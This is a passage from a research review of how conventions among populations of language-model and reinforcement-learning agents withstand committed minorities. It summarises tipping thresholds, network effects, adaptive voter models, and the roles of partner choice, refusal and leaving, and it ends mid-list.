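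This difference would have been hard to predict by questioning one agent. In tests, agents of all four models chose Q and M about equally often in their first meeting, when their memories were empty. The preference for M appeared only when the agents had mixed memories of successes and failures. For instance, Llama 3.1 agents that had failed twice in a row, playing M and then Q, chose M next 85 percent of the time. Those that had failed playing Q and then M chose Q next only 45 percent of the time. Such differences add up over many meetings, so a test for bias has to include agents that already have a history.

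*Indirect tipping* extends the measurement to sets of eight conventions and to very large populations. Flint and colleagues grouped agents by what they remembered, then used the language model's probability of choosing each word in each memory state to calculate where the whole population would settle. They did this for populations that started with an established convention, using Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

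In the DeepSeek populations, the share of committed agents needed to replace one word with another could depend heavily on the direction of the change. For one pair of words, 3 percent were enough to replace the first with the second, but the reverse took more than 63 percent. For another pair, the thresholds were 21 and 29 percent. In yet another pair, one convention gave way spontaneously, and no number of committed agents could bring it back. Flint and colleagues conclude that critical mass is a property of a pair of conventions, not of a population. An operator who knows that format A withstands a 30 percent minority committed to format B still doesn't know how large a minority committed to format C it could withstand.

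Flint and colleagues also found cases in which a population that would not move directly from one convention to another did so through a third. Fewer than 10 percent of the routes through one intermediate convention took less total commitment than the direct change. Such routes were rarer than they would have been if the same thresholds had been assigned to the pairs at random. Still, a full test of robustness with eight conventions has to measure all 56 thresholds, because it has to cover every plausible rival, including those that nobody wants as the final result.

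*Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) reports that the more opinions the uncommitted agents hold, the fewer committed agents it takes to win them over. A population divided among several old formats may therefore be easier to move than one united behind A.

Bin Tareaf's benchmark, from August 2026, covers more models but measures them more coarsely. Groups of 24 agents formed a convention from a list of ten names, and committed agents making up between 10 and 40 percent of the group then promoted another name. The threshold is the smallest tested share at which at least half of the runs flipped:

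| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Tipped at 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| Tipped at 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| Tipped at 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini |
| Did not tip at any tested share | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |
| Formed no convention | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B |

This test did not include a twelfth model, a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. None of the seven measured thresholds fell between 21 and 25 percent, the range found in the experiment with people. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Within the Qwen3 family, the largest model had the convention that was easiest to overturn. In the two models that kept their conventions, a share of outsiders above 40 percent may still overturn them.

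Most of these thresholds are probably on the high side, because each group chose its own incumbent and the outsiders usually had to displace a name that the model favoured. Bin Tareaf measured how hard it is to overturn what Flint Ashery and colleagues call the strong convention. A format that an operator imposes, and that the agents would not have chosen themselves, may be much easier to dislodge.

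Language models may also only be repeating experiments they have read about. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised this objection to the work of Flint Ashery and colleagues in 2025. Bin Tareaf tested it for the formation of conventions. Initially, five of the models agreed on the name at the top of the list from the first meeting, which looked like recall rather than negotiation. When each agent saw the names in a different order, these models still converged, but only after 75 to 129 meetings. Bin Tareaf concluded that some negotiation takes place. He did not repeat the test with committed agents, so the objection remains open for the thresholds.

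His other checks give a further reason to measure each system separately. Presenting the same description of an agent's character as a table instead of a sentence stopped Phi-3 from forming conventions. Telling Llama 3.1 agents to be self-interested took them from never forming a convention to always forming one. A baseline therefore applies only to a particular model and prompt, so researchers have to keep the wording identical when they add partner choice.

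### Fixed networks

In all the populations described so far, any agent could meet any other. On a fixed network, an agent has no partner choice because it meets only its neighbours and can't replace them. Networks whose ties can change are a separate case. Passaro and colleagues (October 2026) measured critical mass on fixed networks, using the recorded response patterns of four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young". In every case, a convention was already established at the start.

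On their most uneven network, every agent had at least four neighbours, the average was 8.6, and a few agents had up to 100. Passaro and colleagues placed the committed agents in three ways and reported the median threshold over all models, word pairs and directions:

| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% | 6% |
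| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% | 15% |

Measured by headcount, a convention on the uneven network is thus about six times as robust against randomly placed outsiders as against outsiders in the best-connected positions. In terms of meetings, though, the three thresholds are nearly the same. In this simulation, an agent with twice as many neighbours takes part in twice as many meetings. The best-connected 2.5 percent of agents have about 55 neighbours each, so they fill about 16 percent of all places in meetings. A random 16 percent of the population also fills 16 percent of the places. The least-connected 35 percent have little more than four neighbours each and fill between 16 and 17 percent. (These figures compare medians, so individual models and word pairs can deviate from them.)

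This suggests that outsiders' share of meetings matters more than their number. Partner choice also changes this share, because an agent that avoids B users lowers their share of its meetings without changing the number of B users. Researchers should therefore report committed agents' share of the population and their share of the other agents' meetings. If partner choice raises the critical mass as a share of the population but not as a share of meetings, it works by keeping outsiders away, not by making agents more resistant to the outsiders they meet.

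The number of neighbours can change the threshold even when the outsiders' positions are random. The next table compares a fully mixed population with a network in which every agent has exactly four neighbours, and gives the median thresholds for overturning the strong and the weak convention:

| Model | Fully mixed: strong / weak | Four neighbours: strong / weak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% / 0.2% | 31% / 0.3% |
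| GPT-4o | 17% / 10% | 12% / 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% / 23% | 42% / 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% / 26% | 13% / 10% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, both conventions were easier to overturn when each agent had four neighbours than when the population was fully mixed. The same was true of the weak convention for QwQ-32B. A baseline from a fully mixed population would therefore make these conventions look harder to overturn than they are when agents have only four neighbours. The strong convention in Llama 3.1 populations became harder to overturn with four neighbours. Passaro and colleagues advise testing more models before generalising.

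Agents that choose their partners tend to end up with a few regular ones, so partner choice changes both how many partners an agent has and who they are. Researchers can't separate these two effects by comparing such a population only with a randomly matched one. They also need a baseline with a fixed network, in which agents have equally few partners but did not choose them. Where having fewer partners makes a convention easier to overturn, as with Phi-4, comparing only with random matching could hide a protective effect of choice.

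The share of outsiders needed with Llama 3.1 also varies a lot with the words and the group size. Flint Ashery and colleagues needed 42 percent outsiders to overturn the strong convention among 24 agents that chose between Q and M. Passaro and colleagues found a median of 24 percent with the same model and memory length, but with 10,000 agents and ordinary English words.

A fixed network can leave a population split even without outsiders. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on each of eight networks, where every agent had three neighbours. Agents chose from ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten meetings. The 432 runs began with no established convention and included no committed agents, so they do not measure critical mass.

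Several conventions often survived to the end, especially where the network was tightly clustered. With a memory of ten meetings, agents on the clustered networks still matched in 89 percent of their final meetings, because most of their neighbours belonged to the same local group. With a longer memory, more conventions stayed in use on both kinds of network, and the final success rate on the less clustered ones fell from nearly 100 percent to 85 percent. Agents that linked separate parts of a network coordinated less well than others because their neighbours followed different conventions.

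A few regular partners and a long memory can therefore be enough to split a population, so a fixed network with equally few partners is the right comparison here too.

### What is missing for current models

The language models with a published threshold in these studies range from Llama 2, released in 2023, to the Qwen3 family, released in spring 2025. Most are open-weight models, and many are small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were leading commercial models in 2024, but newer ones have since replaced them. The work published in 2026 does not cover these newer leading models either. Passaro and colleagues reused response patterns from older models, while Bin Tareaf chose models that run on a single consumer graphics card and states that his results do not establish how frontier models behave.

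There appears to be no published critical mass for any frontier model of 2026. Older results cannot be used to forecast one, because the thresholds show no steady trend from one model generation to the next. In the experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, the threshold for overturning the strong convention fell from 67 percent with Llama 2 to 13 percent with Llama 3, then rose to 42 percent with Llama 3.1. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert presented 240 of their agents' decisions to a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which made the same choice as Gemini 2.0 Flash in 95 percent of cases. This agreement on single decisions is encouraging, but whole populations of the two models could still behave differently, because small differences in how agents respond to their memories can decide which convention wins.

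## Letting agents cut ties with those who disagree

In the 2019 experiment, a learner could stop picking an outsider, but the two had no lasting tie to cut. Many agents do have lasting partners. A firm's trading agent, for example, may deal with the same few suppliers every day. Physicists have modelled the rewiring of such ties since 2006. In their models, cutting ties protects agents from committed outsiders only if agents do it often enough relative to how often they copy a partner. Outsiders can make this harder by having many ties or by seeking out opponents.

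### The adaptive voter model

In a voter model, agents change their opinion by copying a random neighbour. Holme and Newman (2006), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, made the model adaptive by letting agents change their ties as well. An "opinion" here can be any choice that agents copy from one another, such as a data format. One step goes like this:

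1. The simulation picks an agent at random. If the agent has no ties, nothing happens.
2. With probability φ, the agent cuts one of its ties and forms a new one to a random agent that holds the same opinion.
3. Otherwise, the agent copies the opinion of a random neighbour.

When an agent disagrees with a neighbour, it cuts the tie with probability φ and copies the neighbour with probability 1 − φ. Agents sometimes also cut a tie to a like-minded partner, but this only swaps one like-minded partner for another. The run ends when no tie connects two agents that disagree.

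If φ is 0, agents never cut ties, and they keep copying opinions until everyone in each connected part of the network agrees. In a random network where agents have four ties on average, nearly all of them belong to one connected part, so nearly all end up with the same opinion. If φ is 1, nobody changes opinion. Agents move their ties one by one until the original holders of each opinion form a separate group.

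Between these extremes, copying can create new disagreements, while each cut removes one. An agent that switches from A to B now disagrees with all its neighbours that still use A. If agents cut ties fast enough, the disagreements run out before any opinion has spread far, and the network breaks into many small groups.

Holme and Newman simulated 3,200 agents with an average of four ties each and about ten agents per opinion. One giant group formed when the rewiring probability was below about 0.46, and all groups stayed small when it was higher. The agents started without an established convention, and the study included no outsiders. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007), a review, points out that this threshold depends on the initial state, so it may not apply to a population that already has a convention.

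Frequent changes of partner do not by themselves protect an opinion from dying out; agents also have to cut ties because they disagree. *The voter model on random regular graphs with random rewiring* (Avena, Baldasso and colleagues, 2025) studies a network whose ties reconnect at random, regardless of the agents' opinions. In a large population of this kind, the share of each opinion drifts by chance until one opinion takes over.

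### Adding one percent of committed agents

Klamser, Wiedermann and colleagues (2017), in *Zealotry Effects on Opinion Dynamics in the Adaptive Voter Model*, added committed agents to the model. Their main simulations had 800 agents with four ties each on average. The agents started with about 80 opinions, each held by about ten of them. Eight agents, or 1 percent, were committed to an opinion that nobody else held at first. They rewired their ties like everyone else but never copied another agent's opinion. At the start, the committed agents competed with dozens of small groups rather than an incumbent convention.

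At a rewiring probability of 0.04, the committed opinion reached about 98 percent of the agents on average. This is close to the maximum, because about 2 percent of agents in such a network start with no ties. Eight committed agents were enough because the critical mass is zero when agents copy a partner, and occasional rewiring did not change that.

The network broke up at a rewiring probability of about 0.45, with or without committed agents. Just below this threshold, at 0.4, the committed opinion spread further when there were more committed agents or when each of them had more ties. Far above it, at 0.96, the typical group holding the committed opinion had eight members, equal to the number of committed agents.

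Klamser and colleagues then gave each committed agent 20 extra ties to uncommitted agents, to represent the outreach of campaigners and lobbyists. Near the threshold, this increased the reach of the committed opinion fivefold. At 0.96, the reach nearly doubled but remained small. The extra ties make the network denser around the committed agents, and a denser region is harder to break up. Spreading the same number of ties evenly over the population helped the committed opinion much less.

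Outsiders can keep the whole network connected if they have enough extra ties. At a rewiring probability of 0.5, the network stays connected if agents have at least 4.4 ties on average. At 0.75, they need at least nine. Since each tie has two ends, a committed share *n* with *x* extra ties each raises the average by 2*nx*. If the average starts at four and 1 percent of agents are committed, they would therefore need 20 extra ties each at a probability of 0.5 and 250 each at 0.75. If 5 percent were committed, 50 each would be enough at 0.75. A large buyer that can contact hundreds of suppliers may thus keep spreading format B even if the suppliers often drop partners that use it.

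### How fast agents have to cut ties

Klamser and colleagues also derived a formula for the threshold. It is a mean-field approximation, which replaces the detailed network with averages. With *k* ties per agent on average and a committed share *n*, the network breaks up at

φ<sub>c</sub> = 1 − 1 / (1 + *k*(1 − *n*/2)).

The formula is easier to interpret as a ratio of cutting to copying:

φ<sub>c</sub> / (1 − φ<sub>c</sub>) = *k*(1 − *n*/2).

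If few agents are committed, the right-hand side is close to *k*, so according to the formula the network breaks up once agents respond to disagreement by cutting ties about *k* times as often as by copying. The threshold is higher when agents have more ties, because an agent that switches then conflicts with more neighbours.

The simulations confirm that more ties raise the threshold, but not the formula's values:

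| Mean ties per agent | Threshold in simulations | Cuts per copy in simulations | Threshold by formula | Cuts per copy by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 4.4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.81 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 15.4 | 0.85 | 6 | 0.94 | 15 |

Klamser and colleagues put the formula's error at 38 percent when agents have 4.4 ties on average and just under 10 percent when they have 15.4. They expected a large error when agents have few ties. The second figure makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because probabilities close to 1 differ little even when the behaviour behind them differs a lot. In that case, the formula predicts that the network will split at 15 cuts per copy, but it splits at 6. The formula overestimates the cutting needed in every row, so an operator who relied on it to keep all agents connected would get a split much earlier than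 expected.

This form of protection can require frequent cutting. In the simulations, agents with four partners need to cut ties slightly less often than they copy, but agents with 15 have to drop about six disagreeing partners for every one they copy.

How quickly agents change their ties relative to their opinions also matters when opinions change gradually. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, review a model by Liu and colleagues in which agents move towards their neighbours' opinions while forming and dropping ties. In this model, polarisation is more likely to last when opinions adjust slowly, because like-minded agents can separate from the rest before their opinions converge.

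### Outsiders who keep or seek contact

In the main simulations, committed agents also cut ties to opponents and moved to like-minded partners. This is an odd way to promote a convention, so Klamser and colleagues tested two other kinds of committed agents, again as 1 percent of the population and without extra ties.

When the committed agents were passive, meaning they never cut a tie themselves, the threshold stayed at about 0.45, and over a wide range of settings their opinion spread no further than before. The researchers suggest that two effects cancelled out. Passive agents keep more ties to opponents, which helps them make more converts. But they form fewer ties to those converts, who are then easier to win back.

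The other kind of committed agent sought out opponents, always replacing a tie with one to an agent that held a different opinion. This raised the threshold from 0.45 to about 0.77, which means the other agents would have to cut about 3.3 ties per copy, instead of 0.8, to break up the network. Converts added to this effect because they kept forming ties to like-minded agents, including the committed ones, which then moved those ties to new opponents. The committed agents could even reach groups that had already cut themselves off, because no agent in the model can refuse a new tie.

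The outsiders in the 2019 experiment could not approach anyone, so that experiment left out the behaviour that most weakened the agents' protection here.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (August 2026) adds evidence from simulations in which all ordinary agents began with the same convention. These agents followed the majority of what they had seen among their neighbours in the current step and a set number of past steps. They could not move or cut ties. Outsiders could swap places with a random neighbour, which brought them into contact with new agents without changing the network.

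When the outsiders stayed in place, they needed to make up roughly 25 percent of the population to get half of all agents onto the new convention. When they moved even a little, they needed only about a tenth of that share, although they moved at random and did not look for opponents. Longer memories raised the required share, but each further increase in memory raised it by less.

These thresholds also depend on how long a simulation runs. In most settings the new convention eventually took over, so a population that still resisted it after 200 steps could have adopted it by 5,000. When outsiders moved half of the time, agents without memory were about as easy to tip in 200 steps as agents with a ten-step memory were in 5,000.

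The model shows how much outsiders gain from meeting new agents, but not whether ordinary agents could cancel that gain by cutting ties. No study appears to have examined outsiders who seek contact with a settled population whose members can cut ties with them.

### When the new partner can be anyone

*Accelerating consensus on co-evolving networks* (Singh, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) seems to contradict Klamser and colleagues. Agents in its model also cut ties to those who differ from them, yet a committed minority still won over the whole population.

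Each agent held one of two positions on each of five issues and had six ties on average. In each step, the simulation picked an agent and one of its neighbours. If they agreed on at least three issues, the neighbour adopted the agent's position on one issue on which they disagreed. If they agreed on fewer, the agent cut the tie and formed a new one to a random agent, whatever its positions. Committed agents never changed their position on one issue but could change on the other four.

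Without committed agents, rewiring made agreement much harder to reach. The time to consensus grew exponentially with the number of agents, increasing about sevenfold for every additional 100. On a fixed network, it grew only in proportion to the number of agents. With rewiring, agents in the largest camp collected more ties, so the simulation picked them more often as the neighbour, which was the agent that had to change. The largest camp therefore kept losing members.

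Once committed agents made up about 10 percent of the population, everyone quickly adopted their position, and the time this took grew only logarithmically with population size. Xie and colleagues calculated a similar threshold, 9.79 percent, for the naming game without rewiring. This similarity doesn't show that rewiring has no effect, because the two models have different rules and starting states, and the 10 percent threshold depends on how agents take turns. When Singh and colleagues had the agent picked first do the adopting, rewiring sped up consensus, and every committed share they tested led to consensus quickly.

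The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Klamser and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New partner | Random like-minded agent | Random agent |
| Reason to cut a tie | None needed; a fixed probability applies | Agreement on fewer than three of five issues |
| Issues and options | One issue, about 80 opinions | Five issues, two options each |
| Initial support for the committed position | Committed agents only | Committed agents and half of the others |
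| Who changes opinion | The agent picked first | The neighbour, in the main runs |
| Result measured | Final share of the committed opinion | Time until everyone agrees |

Random new ties do not prevent a split by themselves, even though agents that link to random others keep meeting opponents. Shi, Mucha and Durrett (2013), in *A multi-opinion evolving voter model with infinitely many phase transitions*, describe simulations with two equally common opinions, no committed agents and an average of four ties per agent. When new partners were random and agents cut the tie in more than about 74 percent of disagreements, the network still split quickly, and each opinion kept its half of the population. *Evolving Voter Model on Dense Random Graphs* (2015) proves similar results for dense networks but does not establish a sharp threshold.

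The random rule even preserved minorities that the like-minded rule almost eliminated. With random new partners and a rewiring probability of 0.5, about 12 percent of agents still held the minority opinion at the end. With like-minded new partners, the minority almost disappeared whenever the rewiring probability was below the threshold for a split.

A better explanation is that Singh and colleagues chose settings in which the network was sure to stay connected. In their tests without committed agents, the network broke up when each issue had seven options instead of two, or when agents had to agree on at least four issues to keep a tie. Klamser and colleagues also found that committed agents win when the network stays connected. They used the order of opinion updates for which Singh and colleagues needed hardly any committed agents, so the results are compatible.

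Having several issues probably also helped the committed agents. At the start, two agents that disagreed on the contested issue had a 5 in 16 chance of agreeing on at least three of the other four, enough to keep them connected. As the population comes to agree on those other issues, this chance approaches certainty, and disagreement on the contested issue alone then never cuts a tie. In the format example, suppliers that like the buyer's prices, volumes and payment terms would keep dealing with it despite the dispute over format and remain exposed to format B.

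The committed agents also started with much more support. They made up 10 percent of the population and half of the others already agreed with them, so 55 percent held their position before the first meeting.

No study appears to have varied these features one at a time with committed agents present, except for the order in which agents adopt. Researchers have compared rules for new partners, but only in populations without committed agents. The effects of the number of issues and the initial support remain untested.

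### Starting from a settled convention

The main simulations in both studies had an open start, so they don't show how rewiring affects an incumbent convention. Klamser and colleagues ran an additional simulation that combined rewiring, committed agents and an established start, to check their formula and see whether population size matters. All uncommitted agents began with the same opinion, in populations of 400, 800 and 1,600. One percent of agents were committed to another opinion. Agents had an average of 15 ties before each committed agent received 20 more.

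Below a rewiring probability of about 0.85, the committed opinion spread through the network and replaced the incumbent. Above that threshold, the committed opinion's final share fell gradually as the rewiring probability rose, returning to 1 percent when agents only cut ties and never copied. The change at the threshold was sharper in larger populations.

When agents start with a settled convention, a breakup of the network separates the outsiders and their converts from everyone else, rather than leaving dozens of separate groups as it does when agents start with 80 opinions. If the outsiders have converted few agents, the convention has survived.

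Agents in these runs had almost four times as many ties, which by itself raises the threshold, so the higher threshold doesn't mean an established convention is harder to protect. Klamser and colleagues also kept the committed share at 1 percent, so they did not measure a critical mass.

Two papers suggest that a minority may be easier to isolate when opinions start out unevenly divided. *The Evolving Voter Model on Thick Graphs* (2015) reports that the threshold depends on the initial share of each opinion if agents choose new partners at random. Shi and colleagues found that, at a rewiring probability of 0.5, a minority that starts with 10 percent of the agents is quickly cut off and keeps about 10 percent, whereas an evenly divided population does not split quickly. Neither paper included committed agents, who could win converts before they were cut off.

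Agents may not need to break up the network at all. In Cheung, Liu and Szeto (2021), *Role of Zealots on the Adaptive Voter Model*, an agent replaces all its ties each time it updates and then copies a random neighbour. Agents prefer like-minded partners but still form some ties to opponents. When agents were 0.7 likely to link to a like-minded agent and 0.3 likely to link to an opponent, one opinion could dominate as long as each side had the same number of committed agents, amounting to less than about 14 percent of the population per side. The duration of this dominance grew exponentially with population size.

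The same equations give a critical mass if only the outsiders are committed. Let *r* be how many times more likely an agent is to link to a given like-minded agent than to a given opponent. Let *p* be the committed share and *y* the share of all agents that use B, including the committed ones. The population is at rest when as many agents switch to B as switch back to A:

(1 − *y*) · *y* / (*y* + *r*(1 − *y*)) = (*y* − *p*) · (1 − *y*) / (1 − *y* + *ry*).

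The critical mass is the largest *p* for which this equation has a solution with A still in the majority:

*p*\* = (1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*), where *s* = √((*r* + 1) / (2*r*)).

| Preference for like-minded partners (*r*) | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 15% |
| Very strong | Approaches 17% |

In this model, even a moderate preference for like-minded partners lets a convention withstand a committed group of several percent of the population, whereas without it a committed group of any size could overturn the convention. A stronger preference raises the critical mass only a little more, but it slows the change because agents rarely meet those who disagree. The calculation assumes that the population is very large and that outsiders have no extra ties and do not seek contact.

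Evidence from fixed networks also suggests that partial separation helps. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) used the naming game with an established start. On a network with distinct communities, randomly placed committed agents had to make up about 15 percent of the population to win. When the researchers shuffled the ties, which removed the communities, about 9 percent were enough. (The paper calls the shuffled network "rewired", but its agents do not choose partners.)

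However, a split is less secure if the groups remain connected. Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2009), in *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, ran the naming game on a fixed friendship network of 1,127 school students. In 55 percent of the runs, three names were still in use at the end. Starting from such a three-way split, the researchers then committed the best-connected agents to one of the names. Committing about 1 percent of the population was enough to make everyone adopt that name. A weak signal promoting one name to all agents had the same effect, and cutting ties would not protect a group from such a signal.

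### What copying leaves out

Agents in the voter model receive no payoffs. An A user with nine A partners and one B partner copies B one time in ten, while a learner in the format game would stay with A because A earns far more. Copying models therefore understate how well a settled convention resists a few outsiders when nobody can change partners.

These models also leave out the losses from changing partners. An agent loses no trade when it cuts a tie and can immediately find a new partner that accepts it. In reality, a supplier that drops its largest buyer may find nobody to replace it. Ignoring these losses makes protection look easier than it is, while ignoring resistance based on payoffs makes it look harder, so it isn't clear whether the thresholds are too high or too low.

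*On the evolutionary language game in structured and adaptive populations* includes payoffs and rewiring, though apparently no committed agents. When 400 agents replaced partners at random, the results resembled those on a network without rewiring. When agents preferred new partners with high payoffs, almost a quarter of the population ended up with no partners, and average payoffs fell. Counting conventions would not show that partner choice can exclude agents in this way.

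The outcome also depends on the copying rule. *Fragmentation transitions in a coevolving nonlinear voter model* (Min and San Miguel, 2017) changed the rule so that an agent's chance of switching is no longer proportional to the share of its neighbours that disagree. The population could then also stay connected in one network with both opinions in use, for a time that grew exponentially with the population's size. Some transitions between outcomes became abrupt instead of gradual. Thresholds from the simple model, such as 0.45 or 0.77, therefore can't be used to predict how populations of reinforcement learners or language models will behave.

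### What to record in a test

A test with learning agents needs exact rules for when an agent may cut a tie and how it finds its next partner. It matters whether disagreement on the contested convention is enough to end a relationship, or whether agreement on other matters can preserve it. The rules should also cover whether the new partner must already use the same convention and whether it can refuse.

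The rewiring probability has no direct equivalent for agents that learn from payoffs. Researchers can instead count how often agents drop a partner after meeting one that uses the other convention, and how often they switch to its convention. The ratio of drops to switches corresponds to the cuts per copy in the table above. This ratio can change during a run, so researchers should record it over time. Agents that are slow to learn to avoid users of the other convention may switch to it before they start cutting ties.

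The number of ties the outsiders have matters as well as the number of outsiders, both at the start and later. A record of who started each new tie shows whether the outsiders sought contact or the other agents came to them.

At the end of a run, researchers should count the users of each convention, the ties between users of different conventions, and the agents left without partners. They can then tell whether the incumbent convention has held throughout a connected population or survives only in a separate group. If some ties between the groups remain, researchers should continue the run long enough to see whether the split lasts.

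Finally, the test needs a control in which agents change partners equally often but regardless of which convention those partners use. If format A survives just as well in that control, its survival did not depend on avoiding B users.

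## What agents must be able to see and refuse

In the rewiring models, an agent could always cut a tie, and the rule that chose its new partner could look up everyone's opinion. Real agents may lack some of these powers. A supplier's agent may be free to choose its customers but unable to find out which format a new one uses. Or it may know the format but have to serve every caller. The term "partner choice" covers three separate abilities: recognising which convention another agent follows, picking a partner, and refusing or leaving one. What an outsider can still do depends on which of them is missing:

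| Missing ability | What an outsider promoting B can still do |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Meet A users as often as anyone else does, because they can't tell it apart |
| Picking | Reach A users through whatever system assigns partners |
| Refusing | Approach the same A users again and again |
| Leaving | Hold on to an A user for as long as a partnership lasts |

Researchers have tested these abilities mostly in the prisoner's dilemma, with agents that began untrained. Their experiments therefore show how cooperation forms, not whether a settled convention survives an outsider. Some results carry over to the format game, but one of the most important is reversed.

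### Recognising who follows which convention

In their 2020 AAAI paper, Anastassacos and colleagues let 20 agents see whether each of the others had cooperated or defected in its latest game. Each agent picked a partner to play one round with, and the partner could not refuse. The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

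At first the agents picked partners without regard to their past behavior and learned to defect. From about episode 2,500 they could find partners that had just cooperated, and they exploited them. From about episode 5,000 they also learned to defect against partners that had just defected, which reduced the reward for exploitation. After 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation. Under random matching, the agents learned to defect and continued to do so.

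By episode 10,000, about 90 percent of the partners that agents picked had cooperated in their previous game, so seeing a single action was enough for learners to find the partners they wanted. It should work at least as well in the format game, because a committed outsider's last action is always B. Mistakes by A users do little harm, because every agent that last played A is still a safe choice. In the 2020 experiment, agents chose at random in 5 percent of games, which produces the wrong action 2.5 percent of the time. If a tenth of the population is committed to B and all others use A with that error rate, about 18 percent of the agents that last played B are A users.

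In the prisoner's dilemma, most agents learned tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action and so denies a defector any gain. The strategy does not carry over to the format game, where copying a B user means playing B, as the outsider wants.

Copying a partner's last format also misleads other A users. Suppose agent X, an A user, plays B to match an outsider. X's next partner, the A user Y, sees that X last played B and plays B, while X sees that Y last played A and plays A. They mismatch, and if they play again they swap formats and mismatch again. Anastassacos and colleagues noticed a related problem in which an agent that had defected to punish a defector was less likely to be picked in the next round, because the others saw only that it had defected. Agents that can adapt to their partners therefore need a longer record or a declared format to recognize one another.

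A general reputation score would not be enough either. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each agent a public score that rose by one when it cooperated and fell by one when it defected. This works in the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone wants to meet cooperators, but agents in the format game need to know which format another agent uses. A score could even help the outsider. If a large buyer ran the scoring system and awarded points for using B, agents looking for reputable partners would find B users.

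### Picking without a right to refuse

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested populations of five agents. At the start of each episode, every agent picked a partner by reputation and played ten rounds with it. The picked agent could not refuse or leave. Depending on the condition, however, agents could punish their partners, agents in other pairs, or both.

The agents learned to pick cooperators almost every time, but whether a population became cooperative depended on the punisher's net payoff from punishing a defector. When punishers lost three points, no population became cooperative, even with public reputations and free choice of partners. When they gained two points, every population did. In that case, partner selection raised cooperation further if partners punished each other, but slightly slowed learning if third parties did the punishing.

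The failure with costly punishment seems to contradict the 2020 experiment, in which picking partners by their last action was enough. One possible reason is that Dasgupta and Musolesi ran too few episodes. They ran 2,000, and the agents in the 2020 experiment were still mostly defecting at that point. But the comparison is rough because the episodes differ in length. Trial runs had also suggested that 2,000 episodes were enough for the agents' behaviour to settle.

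The same rules in the format game show how much refusing and leaving are worth. Take an A user that picks one A user per episode and that one outsider picks in return, with ten rounds per partnership:

| Rights of the picked agent | Rounds with the outsider | Outsiders' picks per episode that bring B to half of its rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 20 | 1 |
| Can leave after one round | 1 of 11 | 10 |
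| Can refuse beforehand | 0 of 10 | No number is enough |

A right to leave gives much of the protection of a right to refuse if partnerships last many rounds, but none if they last only one. A right to refuse protects an agent only if it can identify outsiders before partnering with them.

The 2020 experiment also didn't let agents turn down a partner before playing, and neither did the two later University of Warwick experiments on leaving, described below.

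### Leaving without picking

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, criticised the 2020 design for assuming that agents can pick anyone without consent and see the past behaviour of the whole population. In their own experiment, 20 agents could only stay or leave. Each round had three steps:

1. Each agent saw its current partner's last action and decided whether to stay. If either wanted to leave, the partnership ended.
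2. The simulation paired the agents without partners at random.
3. All pairs played one round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which newly paired agents could also see each other's last action.

This was enough for cooperation to emerge. By episode 100,000, agents cooperated nearly 80 percent of the time, and the rate levelled off at around 85 percent in longer runs. Many learned out-for-tat, the rule of staying with a partner that cooperated and leaving one that defected. The share of agents changing partners in a round fell from about 45 to about 20 percent.

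Agents learned whom to leave before they learned to cooperate. Leung and Turrini explain that out-for-tat is easy to learn because an agent always benefits from staying with a cooperator and loses nothing by leaving a defector. The equivalent rule in the format game, leaving after a mismatch, should be just as easy to learn. An A user that leaves a B user gives up a partnership worth nothing and may find one worth 5 points per round. Ordinary B users also have reason to leave, whereas a defector in the prisoner's dilemma does better by keeping a cooperating partner.

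This order of learning is encouraging, because A users need to start avoiding B users before they switch to B themselves. But the agents in this experiment met defectors from the beginning, whereas A users in a settled population have hardly ever met a B user. Designers could build the rule in rather than leave agents to learn it. When Leung and Turrini forced all agents to follow out-for-tat, cooperation spread faster.

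### Trial rounds with strangers

In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), 20 agents could not see a new partner's past and had to play one round with that partner before they could leave. They could learn one policy for the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds.

Almost all agents learned to defect in the first round. Most then stayed with their partner and cooperated from the second round on, but left partners that kept defecting. After five million episodes, about 75 percent of games ended in mutual cooperation. When agents could learn separate policies for the first, second and later rounds, the figure was only about 60 percent, because they often defected in the second round as well.

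The opening defection should not carry over to the format game. An agent gains nothing by mismatching a stranger on purpose, so it should open with A as long as most strangers use A. The slower learning may well carry over, which would give an outsider more time to convert agents that had not yet learned to leave. Out-for-tat became the dominant rule between episodes 3,000 and 20,000 when agents could see a stranger's last action, but only between 10,000 and 100,000 when they couldn't. The two experiments also used slightly different learning rules, which may explain part of the gap.

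Once agents know the rule, the cost of trial rounds depends on how long good partnerships last. Assume the following:

- Ten percent of the strangers an A user meets are outsiders that always play B, and the rest always play A.
- The A user learns a stranger's format by playing one round, and then leaves if the stranger played B.
- It stays with another A user for *L* rounds in total, after which the partnership ends for unrelated reasons.
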